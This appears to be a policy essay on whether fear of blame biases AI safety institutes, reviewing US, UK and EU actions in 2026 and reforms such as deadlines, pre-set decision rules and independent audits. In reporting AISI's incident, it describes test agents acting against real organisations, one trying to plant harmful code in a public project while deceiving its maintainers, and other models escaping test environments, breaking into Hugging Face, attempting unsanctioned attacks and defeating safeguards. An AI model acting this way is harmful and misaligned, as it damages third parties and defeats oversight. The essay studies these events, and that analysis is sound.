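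UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives ranges for some of its many numbers. In one study it describes, people without scientific training wrote instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. The odds of a workable result were 4.7 times as high for those using AI models as for those using only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, the success rate with AI would be about 54 percent, with a range from about 41 to 66 percent. Readers can see that AI clearly helped in this study, but that the size of the benefit is uncertain.

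Many charts show standard errors, which describe how much a score might vary if AISI had chosen different tasks. Suppose a model averages 50 percent on 25 tasks, and the standard deviation of its success rates is 40 points. The standard error is 40 divided by the square root of 25, or 8 points. A bar showing one standard error in each direction would run from 42 to 58 percent, and a 95 percent interval would be about twice as wide.

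Error bars don't show whether evaluators drew out everything a model could do. When AISI improved the tools and instructions it gave one model, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's warning that it might be underestimating models matters more than the error bars because it gives the direction of the possible error, which is that models could be more dangerous than their scores suggest.

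AISI added that the report was not a forecast, that readers should not overinterpret small differences, and that success in tests might not carry over to the real world. A careful scientist would include such caveats too, so they don't prove that anyone was avoiding blame. Their absence from the DeepSeek release doesn't prove it either.

AISI's decision not to name models or companies is more revealing, though it also has more than one explanation. In one comparison, experts needed 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break another's. Customers would want to know which model was which, and the company with the weaker safeguards would presumably not want them to know. Anonymity protects AISI's relationship with developers and makes it harder to blame the institute later for passing a particular model. AISI says it wanted to show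 general trends instead of ranking companies. It does name models elsewhere, and in September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The report also does not say whether any model had crossed a capability threshold, although AISI wrote that it tests models against developers' own thresholds. It is more direct about safeguards, saying that AISI's experts found a way around them in every system they tested. The UK government's press release for the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, also mentioned this weakness but said that "huge strides" were being made. In both countries, the government's announcement used more confident language, and much of the detail needed to judge it was in the evaluators' results.

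AISI has since published findings that reflect badly on its own work. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted without authorization against real people and organizations. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, wrote that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". An institute that always chose silence or reassurance would have published neither. The incident disclosure is weaker evidence of candor than the monitoring study, because the people affected could have made the incident public themselves, and disclosing it first may have been the safest choice.

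## What have the British, American and European bodies done so far?

The institutes' record is short, and most of what they did in 2025 and 2026 can be explained by something other than blame, such as national security, understaffing, politics or industry pressure. An event supports the blame theory only if that theory predicts it and the other explanations don't. It also matters who made the decision. If the White House tells evaluators to stop publishing, their silence isn't evidence of what they themselves feared.

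### The June restrictions on Anthropic's models

In May 2026 the American center, then called CAISI, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) described this as a sharp change for a White House that had put fast innovation first. The administration went much further in June.

Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, told the US administration that it had found a possible way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic cut off all users a day later. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A Wall Street Journal reporter said in PBS's *Anthropic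 disables new AI model after White House security directive* that this was the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company that its models weren't safe for the public.

Blame avoidance predicts this kind of caution. If officials had done nothing after Amazon's warning and someone had then used the flaw in an attack, the failure would have been easy to trace, because journalists would have asked who received the warning and when. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent received it, according to a source quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The burden of a false alarm fell on a company that could complain loudly, which should have pushed officials toward leniency, but the warning apparently influenced them more.

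Concern for security explains the decision about as well. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests. But cybersecurity experts later wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. If they were right, officials who cared only about security had no reason to single out Anthropic. Officials might have had a political reason, because the Department of War had already labeled the company a supply chain risk and the two were in court. Politics explains less well why OpenAI, reportedly at the government's request, limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners in late June.

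According to the same official, CAISI and the NSA told Anthropic that its first fixes weren't good enough, and the company had to make more. An institute that feared losing access to models should have been easier to satisfy, but for those three weeks Anthropic needed the evaluators' approval more than they needed its cooperation, so they could be strict. Competent testers would also have rejected fixes that didn't work, whatever their incentives. The account comes from one unnamed official on the government's side of the dispute, so it may flatter the evaluators.

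### The halt in American publication

In June officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, linked the directive to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. On June 30 Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House advisers, asking them to let CAISI publish again where possible. He praised the center's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

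A lack of staff is a weak explanation for the halt, since CAISI had a director at the time and had been publishing until then. Security is a better explanation, because attackers can learn where to look from a report that a certain safeguard fails. But officials could have asked CAISI to leave out sensitive details.

The halt was also incomplete. In July CAISI and AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna to the Commerce Secretary (Khanna 2026) quotes the assessment's finding that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". Officials had a strong reason to withhold that finding if they worried only about misuse, because anyone can download Kimi K3, but no reason if they worried about complaints from American developers.

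This pattern is some of the better evidence for blame avoidance in the American record, but it comes from only one report. The center was already under orders to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and companies thinking of using Kimi K3 needed the warning. AISI was a co-author and might have published the results alone. Protecting American companies for commercial reasons would also produce the same pattern.

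Neither security nor fear of blame explains another omission. Khanna cited press reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the 2025 release on DeepSeek had included a figure for them. Such results would not help a hacker, and few people in Washington would have attacked CAISI for publishing them. The administration may have wanted calmer relations with Beijing, or the center may have had other priorities. Khanna asked the department to explain the blocked reports by September 1. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still described the center, by then called CAISSI, as having stopped publishing its research.

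The evaluators didn't choose the halt, so while it may show that their superiors feared embarrassment, it doesn't show that fear of blame had changed the evaluators' own judgments.

### The unpublished testing framework

On August 3 a White House official said that the administration had finalized its voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, but did not immediately say what the tests measured or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The White House planned to share the details of the framework only with participating companies, according to sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according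 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the documents. The government quickly handed over 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes screenshots of the redactions.

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since developers could game published tests and a foreign government could learn from them which abilities American agencies can detect. But Axios reported that the framework was also expected to contain rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and the handling of models during early access. Publishing those rules would do little to help an attacker, so security is a weaker explanation for their secrecy.

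Secrecy also protects the officials who set the threshold. If a model below the threshold helps someone shut down a power grid, nobody outside the process can argue that the threshold was too high. If the government holds back a harmless model, the developer can't publicly dispute the standard. The Next Web called the framework a "de facto gating mechanism" that companies can't publicly evaluate or challenge.

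However, the theory would have explained publication just as easily, because officials can also defend themselves by pointing to a published rule they followed, as the AI Office can with the EU's compute threshold. So neither a secret threshold nor a public one is evidence for the theory. It would be better supported if officials chose secrecy mainly where they expected to make exceptions. The administration may have wanted to keep the freedom to make exceptions, since in June it had restricted two models and released them again within three weeks, but this is a guess made after the event.

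Secrecy could also bring more blame later. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in Protect Democracy's case, argues that it invites corruption and "mistakes that could be avoided with greater transparency". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard definition under which an agency is accountable if others can observe its conduct, demand reasons for it and impose consequences. Congress has some ability to demand reasons and impose consequences, but it can't do either well without the information. If a disaster led to an inquiry, investigators could probably obtain the framework, and officials would then have to defend both its contents and the decision to hide it.

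### Who controls the American center?

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, left four days after he started in April. According to Khanna, many people blamed the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) called Fall's departure a resignation, but Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced out both men. The head of NIST then became acting director, and the center still had no permanent director in November.

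Leaver found that utility commissioners with shorter terms opened fewer reviews, which suggests that an insecure director would avoid fights with companies. But those terms lasted years, while CAISI's directors lasted only days or months. Neither departure appears to have followed a missed hazard or a false alarm. Staff who watched them may have learned to avoid offending the White House. That lesson could make them lenient toward a company the president likes and strict toward one he dislikes, so it doesn't move a decision threshold in any fixed direction.

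Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the administration had asked officials at the center to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

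Theories of blame avoidance would not have predicted this arrangement. Politicians who want to avoid blame usually leave risky decisions to others, and in James and colleagues' experiment people blamed politicians more when they were involved. A White House that feared blame for a missed hazard could have left the center deep inside NIST, where few voters would notice it. A simpler explanation is that the White House wanted to control a sensitive subject, especially after a summer of alarming incidents. The arrangement's informality does fit these theories, since it gives the White House influence without an official record of responsibility.

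The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, also removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. Wang (2026) explains in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* that the department did this after the Census Bureau issued a report tied to a think tank aligned with the president, so the change had nothing to do with AI. It could still affect evaluators. If a political appointee asked a scientist to change "likely" to "possible" in a report on an AI model, the scientist could have refused under the old policy by citing the rule. Now the scientist would have to refuse on personal judgment, which is riskier. The change makes defensive reporting more likely, but it isn't evidence that anyone has softened an AI finding.

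### Britain's access to American models

When AISI dropped "Safety" from its name in February 2025, the British government said that the institute would focus on serious security risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. This resembles Weaver's strategy of limiting the agenda, because an institute can't be criticized for its views on a subject it doesn't study. Diplomacy explains the change at least as well, since Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, and the new American administration disliked government work on bias. Ministers made the change, so it reveals little about AISI's staff.

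AISI's standing rose after that. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and that security experts cited them widely. An institute that preferred silence could have taken much longer without anyone finding it strange.

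AISI's access to models then failed repeatedly. The American directive of June 12 cut off British users along with all other foreigners. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that the British government lobbied for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called this a "worrying precedent" in a post quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. However, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before.

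Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. An official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", according to a Politico report relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). AISI regained access after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

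The theory predicts that evaluators who depend on access will soften their findings to keep it, which assumes that criticism makes losing access more likely. In two of these cases the US government caused the loss, and it cut Britain off without reference to anything AISI had written. The Mythos 5.1 decision is harder to interpret because it came about a month after AISI publicly named an Anthropic model in a report on dangerous behavior, though the timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic was retaliating.

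The chance of losing access whatever it says can even make AISI less lenient, because it has less reason to protect access it may lose anyway. In the earlier example, the risk that a developer would retaliate by withdrawing access added 2 units to the expected loss from a false alarm and raised the institute's threshold to about 0.57. If there is a 30 percent chance that Washington will cut off access anyway, retaliation matters only in the other 70 percent of cases. It then adds 1.4 units instead of 2, and the threshold falls to about 0.52.

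AISI kept publishing unwelcome findings, including its September results on GPT-6 Astra and a December study showing that AI agents were becoming harder to monitor. This counts against the strongest version of the theory, in which dependence on access silences an institute altogether. It doesn't rule out a milder effect, because nobody outside AISI can compare what it published with what it withheld. AISI might also believe that Washington is more willing to share models with a discreet partner.

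In October AISI issued technical guidance for developers on gaps in how they train and evaluate advanced models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). AISI has no power to issue anything stronger than advice, so its use of advice is not evidence of motive, even though advice suits an institute that fears blame because a developer that ignores it bears the responsibility.

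### AISI's own incident

The hardest case for the theory began on July 25, 2026, when AI agents in one of AISI's cyber tests started acting against real people and organizations. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. It stopped all related tests within about an hour and disabled internal access to the most capable models. AISI published an account on August 4, according to Cyber Daily, even though the mistake was its own, which gave its staff an unusually strong motive to hide or minimize it.

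AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts that AISI ran with seven models while comparing two simulated networks. In 10 of the attempts, agents took actions beyond their task, 19 in total by AISI's count. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a publicly used software project and to deceive its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

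Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 attempts (21 percent). The other two came from one of 35 attempts with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are poor estimates of how the models would behave elsewhere, because AISI had switched off some of the developers' safeguards and given the agents open internet access. The attempts also weren't independent, since some agents reused material that an earlier one had left online.

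AISI admitted mistakes of its own, whereas a simple theory of blame avoidance predicts that it would have said little, delayed, or blamed the developers. It did name the developers' models, which it had avoided doing in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But it also acknowledged that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It disclosed that it had set up some tasks wrongly, so that agents appeared to have no way to succeed except by going beyond the intended limits. It had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. AISI promised to search its past tests for similar behavior and said it intended to work with METR on an outside review.

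Fear of blame could have led AISI to publish, because too many outsiders already knew. The software project's reviewer had seen the code, a member of the public had examined it, and AISI had to contact GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left there. Hinterleitner and Sager's model gives a way to compare the options. Suppose that if AISI had stayed silent, the story had an 80 percent chance of becoming a scandal, and a scandal involving a cover-up had a 60 percent chance of seriously damaging the institute. The risk of serious damage from staying silent would then be 48 percent. If AISI published, the story would certainly come out, but the risk of serious damage might be only 20 percent, so a purely selfish official would publish.

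The timing also reduced the blame AISI risked by disclosing. OpenAI and Anthropic had just reported similar incidents, so AISI could describe its settings as "common practice" among evaluators. Parts of its account are plainly reassuring. AISI called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and described the agents' conduct as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", which makes an accident sound like a discovery. The hour it took to contain the problem is counted from the alert, which came up to three days after the behavior began.

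The public did not agree on whom to blame. Country News named the companies in its headline, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*, while Simon Willison (2026), a widely read programmer, wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". The law firm Pinsent Masons mentioned commentators who wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to advertise the developers' products. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes a warning from the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that detecting such behavior afterward "will not be enough", which applied to AISI as much as to anyone.

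Reputation theory explains the disclosure somewhat better than blame avoidance, which explains why AISI published something but less easily explains why it published so much. AISI depends on the respect of researchers and security specialists, who expect a detailed account after an accident. By admitting errors that outsiders could not easily have found, such as the badly set up tasks, it gave up some of its reputation for skill to protect its reputation for honesty.

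Still, reputation theory can explain too many outcomes. If AISI had stayed silent, one could have said it was protecting its technical reputation, and Maor and colleagues found that Israel's banking regulator tended to stay silent on issues where its reputation was strong. AISI's agents had targeted real people, and its staff may simply have felt a duty to tell those people and other evaluators.

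The search of past tests could provide better evidence of whether AISI is avoiding blame. Suppose it turned up an incident from 2025 that nobody outside AISI had noticed. The chance of a scandal if AISI said nothing might then be 10 percent instead of 80, and the total risk of staying silent only 6 percent, well below the 20 percent risk of publishing. If AISI published anyway, it would be hard to argue that it was avoiding blame.

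The incident could also make future tests less informative. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access and is building tighter network controls. These precautions are sensible, but an agent that can't download its usual tools may score lower, and a real attacker would face no such limit. Many people would blame AISI for a second incident, while few would learn that a restricted test had missed a dangerous ability. An institute trying to avoid blame would therefore restrict its tests more than it should. AISI says it wants to keep its tests realistic, and it could show that they still are by running the same model with and without the new controls in a sealed copy of the internet.

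### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office could do little about these models before August 2026. Chatham House reported that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and that the American directive took it away days later. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post and urged the Office to use its powers more actively. The Office was already facing criticism for passivity when those powers began on August 2.

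The Office acted quickly. On September 1 the Commission confirmed that it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 developers, some about safety and others about copyright, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, Mätzler reported. The Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened reporting channels for the public, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models. A purely defensive agency might not want such channels, because every tip creates a dated record of what it knew, but the Act provides for some of them, so the Office wasn't entirely free to choose.

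The Commission took a sharper tone in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies that it was "high time" to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), it had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. Such warnings are easy to issue and help the Commission answer the charge of passivity, but they may also persuade companies to cooperate.

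In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the EU AI Office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the summer's incidents. The Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report.

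The Office's request for more documents fits the prediction that an evaluator with legal powers will press developers harder than one that depends on goodwill. The support is weak, because requesting documents is much less confrontational than publishing a finding that a developer disputes. Officials made the request even though they could have said they lacked the authority, since lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

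By early December, there appeared to be no public record of a fine, a recall, an order to correct a model, or a Commission decision designating a particular model as posing systemic risk. Investigators normally collect documents before reaching a conclusion, and the evaluation unit had only 36 staff, or about one for each developer that received a request. The requests could also be the kind of delay described earlier, in which officials look active while avoiding a verdict. Writing to 30 companies at once spares the Office from accusing any one of them. The delay theory would look stronger if the Office had full answers by late 2027 and was still asking questions.

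### How the record compares with the predictions

| What blame avoidance predicts | What happened | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Officials become over-cautious after a warning that others can trace | The US restricted two Anthropic models after Amazon's warning and freed them 18 days later | Weak support; security and politics also explain it |
| Officials withhold findings that could bring complaints from powerful companies | CAISI stopped most publication, but a critical report on a Chinese model still appeared | Weak to moderate support; superiors imposed the halt, and the pattern rests on one report |
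| Officials hide the standards that others could judge them by | The American testing framework remained unpublished | Almost none; the theory could also explain a published standard |
| Politicians keep risky decisions at a distance | The White House brought CAISSI closer, but informally | Weak evidence against |
| Evaluators soften their findings to keep access to models | AISI lost access several times and kept publishing unwelcome findings | Moderate evidence against complete silence; a milder effect remains possible |
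| Agencies hide their own mistakes or blame others | AISI published a detailed account of its incident within about a week | Moderate evidence against the simple theory; outsiders already knew part of the story |
| A body with legal powers presses developers harder | The AI Office rejected voluntary documents as insufficient and demanded more | Weak support; it has not published a disputed finding |
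| Officials delay when any verdict could bring blame | The AI Office sent requests but announced no penalties | Almost none; this is also the normal way to begin an investigation |

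## Which institutional designs counteract the bias?

Whether a reform would help an AI safety institute depends on which way fear of blame pushes it. A deadline that forces an over-cautious agency to decide could make a lenient agency worse. Under the earlier decision rule, a reform against over-caution has to raise the blame officials expect for false alarms or lower the blame they expect for missed hazards, and a reform against leniency has to do the opposite. Nobody seems to have tested such a reform inside an AI institute, so most of the evidence comes from drug regulation, clinical trials, pollution control, forecasting and aviation.

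### Deadlines and the cost of caution

An over-cautious regulator can avoid blame by delaying, because a late decision doesn't look like a wrong one. A deadline counteracts this by making delay a visible failure. The FDA's approval times fell after it accepted review targets in 1992, although it also hired more reviewers.

The review deadlines may have made drug approvals less safe. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds that a drug would later be withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the first group. If 2 percent of the other drugs were withdrawn, for example, about 10 percent of the drugs approved just before a deadline would be. The estimate is very uncertain because withdrawals are rare, with a 95 percent confidence interval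 for the odds ratio of 1.3 to 27.8.

FDA officials disputed some of the data, and the researchers made corrections but stood by their conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines, and signs that the deadlines had cut short final deliberations. Difficult drugs probably take longer to review, which might explain part of the pattern. If so, however, the drugs that missed their deadlines should have been the most dangerous, and the 2008 comparison counted those in the group not approved just before a deadline.

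In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would make testing compulsory and set a deadline for it. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the American center, then still called CAISI, would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the testing requirement would then have the least effect when the center was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

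Automatic permission could also give officials a new way to avoid blame. Suppose a missed hazard and a false alarm each bring blame of 1. An official who lets the deadline pass gets only half the blame for a missed hazard, because the release was automatic, plus 0.05 for being late. If p is the probability of danger, the expected blame is 0.5p + 0.05 for letting the deadline pass, p for clearing the model and 1 − p for warning against it. Letting the deadline pass brings the least blame when p is between 10 and 63 percent. Without that option, the official would warn at any probability above 50 percent. Requiring the institute to publish its current estimate at the deadline would remove the option of saying nothing.

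Another remedy for over-caution is requiring agencies to report the harm caused by their false alarms. In the earlier example, the agency that received a quarter of the blame for its false alarms restricted models at a 3 percent chance of danger, although the public would have preferred 10 percent. If an annual report raised its share of the blame to half, the threshold would rise to about 5 percent. The evidence for this remedy is mostly theoretical. American nuclear regulators already have to show that many of their new demands are worth the cost, and critics still call them over-cautious.

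A cost report could also overcorrect and push the agency toward leniency if it relied on the easiest numbers to collect, which would mostly be the developer's losses. After the Commerce Department's 18-day restriction on two Anthropic models in June, for example, the company could have calculated its lost sales within a week. Finding out which hospitals had gone without a tool for detecting flaws in their software would have taken much longer, and nobody could have counted the attacks that the restriction prevented.

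### Secure jobs, legal access and a duty to publish

Leaver found that utility commissioners on longer terms opened more reviews, which is the best evidence that job security reduces leniency. OpenAI's proposal would make the American center permanent by law and have its director report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior official. According to Khan, a draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year, ten times the center's current budget. Permanent status and more funding would make the center harder to threaten, but a director without a fixed term could still lose the job as quickly as the last two did.

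OpenAI also wants AI researchers to serve temporary "tours of duty" in government. This would bring in expertise that the center can't easily find elsewhere, but Leaver's theory suggests a danger, because an evaluator who plans to return to an AI company in two years is in much the same position as a commissioner on a short term. Khan points out that the proposal doesn't mention cooling-off periods or conflict-of-interest rules. These would reduce the problem but also make the jobs less attractive. Longer terms, however, make it harder to remove incompetent officials.

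A legal right to test models addresses an institute's fear of losing access. In the earlier example, that fear raised the institute's threshold for warning from 0.31 to 0.57, so a secure right of access would bring it back to 0.31. Companies can usually withdraw access they grant voluntarily, even when it is as generous as the "employee-like access" Anthropic has given a team from the testing group METR. The EU's AI Office has a legal right to test models, but its first months provide only weak evidence that the right makes evaluators stricter.

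Giving an institute the legal power to demand any model could overcorrect the bias. The institute could no longer excuse a missed hazard by saying that the developer never sent the model. If it then received most of the blame for missed hazards while developers' complaints had little influence, it would become too cautious. Companies might also cooperate less, sending only what the law requires and leaving the institute to work out how to run the model.

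A duty to publish findings, or explain why not, makes a decision not to publish easier to trace. If the law had required this in June 2026, the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing would have had to put a reason on record. OpenAI's proposal would require developers to disclose the government's findings and their own response. The policy framework Anthropic (2026) published in June would have independent evaluators publish their reviews, and would let developers redact sensitive passages only if they described the kind of information removed.

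Experience with clinical trials suggests that such a duty needs a penalty behind it. American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results within a year of finishing. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41 percent had met the deadline, and 36 percent had not reported at all. The government had not fined anyone. An AI institute under a similar duty might publish on time but write blandly, or avoid running tests whose results it would not want to publish.

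### Decision rules fixed before the test

Evaluators who choose their criteria after seeing a result can explain away whatever would cause trouble. A rule written beforehand prevents them from either playing down a risk or exaggerating it. For example, an institute could commit to issuing a warning if a model completes a simulated attack in at least 3 of 10 attempts. Neither a developer who opposed a warning nor a minister who wanted one could then argue about whether 3 successes were enough.

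Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found evidence for this in 2015, in large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease that a US government institute had funded. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 trials reported one. Improvements in ordinary heart care may explain part of the drop, since they left less room for new treatments to help. But the drop is large, and many of the later trials did find benefits on outcomes that the researchers hadn't named in advance.

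Fixed rules go out of date. The legal research group LawAI warns that a threshold can cover systems that no longer deserve special attention while missing dangerous ones below it, and that legislators tend not to include a way to update it. Rules also protect evaluators from blame when they keep quiet about dangers that the protocol misses. One answer is to let evaluators depart from the rule if they record their reason before they know the outcome.

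A rule can constrain officials even if parts of it are secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that the government keep its tests of hacking ability classified but publish a general capability or computing threshold, so that developers know whether their models face review. An institute could also give a dated copy of its full rule to an outside auditor, who could check later whether the institute had followed it.

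### Separating those who measure from those who decide

Officials who must act on their own risk estimates have a reason to keep them low, and evaluators have less reason to do so if someone else must act on the estimates. The EU followed this principle after the BSE crisis when it created the European Food Safety Authority to assess risks and left decisions about them to the Commission and national governments. There is little evidence on whether the split improved decisions. It can also let both sides escape blame, because the scientists can say they only supplied an estimate and the politicians can say they only followed the science.

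Under the American executive order, the NSA director both sets the classified threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside experts are in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centers work under long-term government contracts that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

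The proposal would change the director's exposure to blame without favoring caution or leniency. A director who overruled an assessor would be easy to blame for a missed hazard after clearing a model, or for a false alarm after flagging one. Agreeing with the assessor would protect the director in both cases. The burden of proof would stay where it is. Developers would still volunteer their models, and a model would count as covered only once the director said so.

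The assessors would be independent of developers but not of the government. The NSA belongs to the same department that would sponsor them, so a center that often embarrassed the director might worry about its next contract. A separate Federation of American Scientists proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, lists alignment with government priorities among the strengths of such centers. The assessors' disagreements with the director would probably be classified too, so they would affect blame only if Congress or a later inquiry could read them. The Federation acknowledges that another layer of review takes time and money, but considers this manageable because these centers already have secure facilities and qualified staff.

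### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An outside audit can expose both kinds of mistake, but only if the auditor has no reason to please the organization under review. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

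For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, rechecked some of their readings and later added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers applied them all to the same auditors.

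Anthropic suggested similar measures for AI in its June framework. It warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for whoever will ask the least of them, and proposed that agencies rate evaluators and assign good ones at random in high-stakes cases. It also suggested paying evaluators from a common industry fund. Khan suggests instead that the government carry out the assessments itself, since there are only about five leading developers.

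After a testing accident, Britain's AISI said it intended to work with METR on an outside review. METR is well qualified, but a reviewer appointed by Parliament would have less reason to stay on good terms with AISI. Auditors can fear blame too, and if they were blamed only for the hazards they overlooked, they would recommend caution every time.

### Judging forecasters by process, outcome or both

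Scoring evaluators' forecasts is another way to weaken the influence of blame. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe how critics blame American intelligence agencies for false positives and false negatives in turn, a pattern they call "accountability ping-pong". They propose accuracy scores that both sides would accept in advance, which would separate how likely an event was from how much anyone feared it.

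A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a wrong forecast made with certainty. Its main advantage is that forecasters can expect the best score by reporting what they really think. Suppose an evaluator believes there is a 20 percent chance that hackers will get around a model's safeguards within a month. Reporting 20 percent gives an expected score of 0.32. Reporting 10 percent to reassure people, or 30 percent to be on the safe side, raises it to 0.34, which is worse.

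Managers also have to decide whether to judge people by their accuracy or by how carefully they work. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared the two in a ten-month forecasting tournament with 1,850 people and 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They randomly assigned most participants to one of three systems:

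- Under outcome accountability, only accuracy counted.
- Under process accountability, forecasters earned points for good working habits and for explanations that other forecasters found useful.
- Under hybrid accountability, both counted equally.

The outcome group's forecasts scored 0.28 on average, the hybrid group's 0.30 and the process group's 0.33. On yes-or-no questions, a person would get these scores by always giving the correct answer a probability of 63, 61 and 59 percent, respectively. The gap widened over the ten months. One explanation is that people judged by process can protect themselves by sticking to standard practice, so they have less reason to try something better. But process accountability made people's explanations more useful to others, and the hybrid group had some of both advantages.

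A fourth group, whom nobody held accountable, did much worse, scoring 0.41. That comparison is weaker because Chang and colleagues did not assign this group at random.

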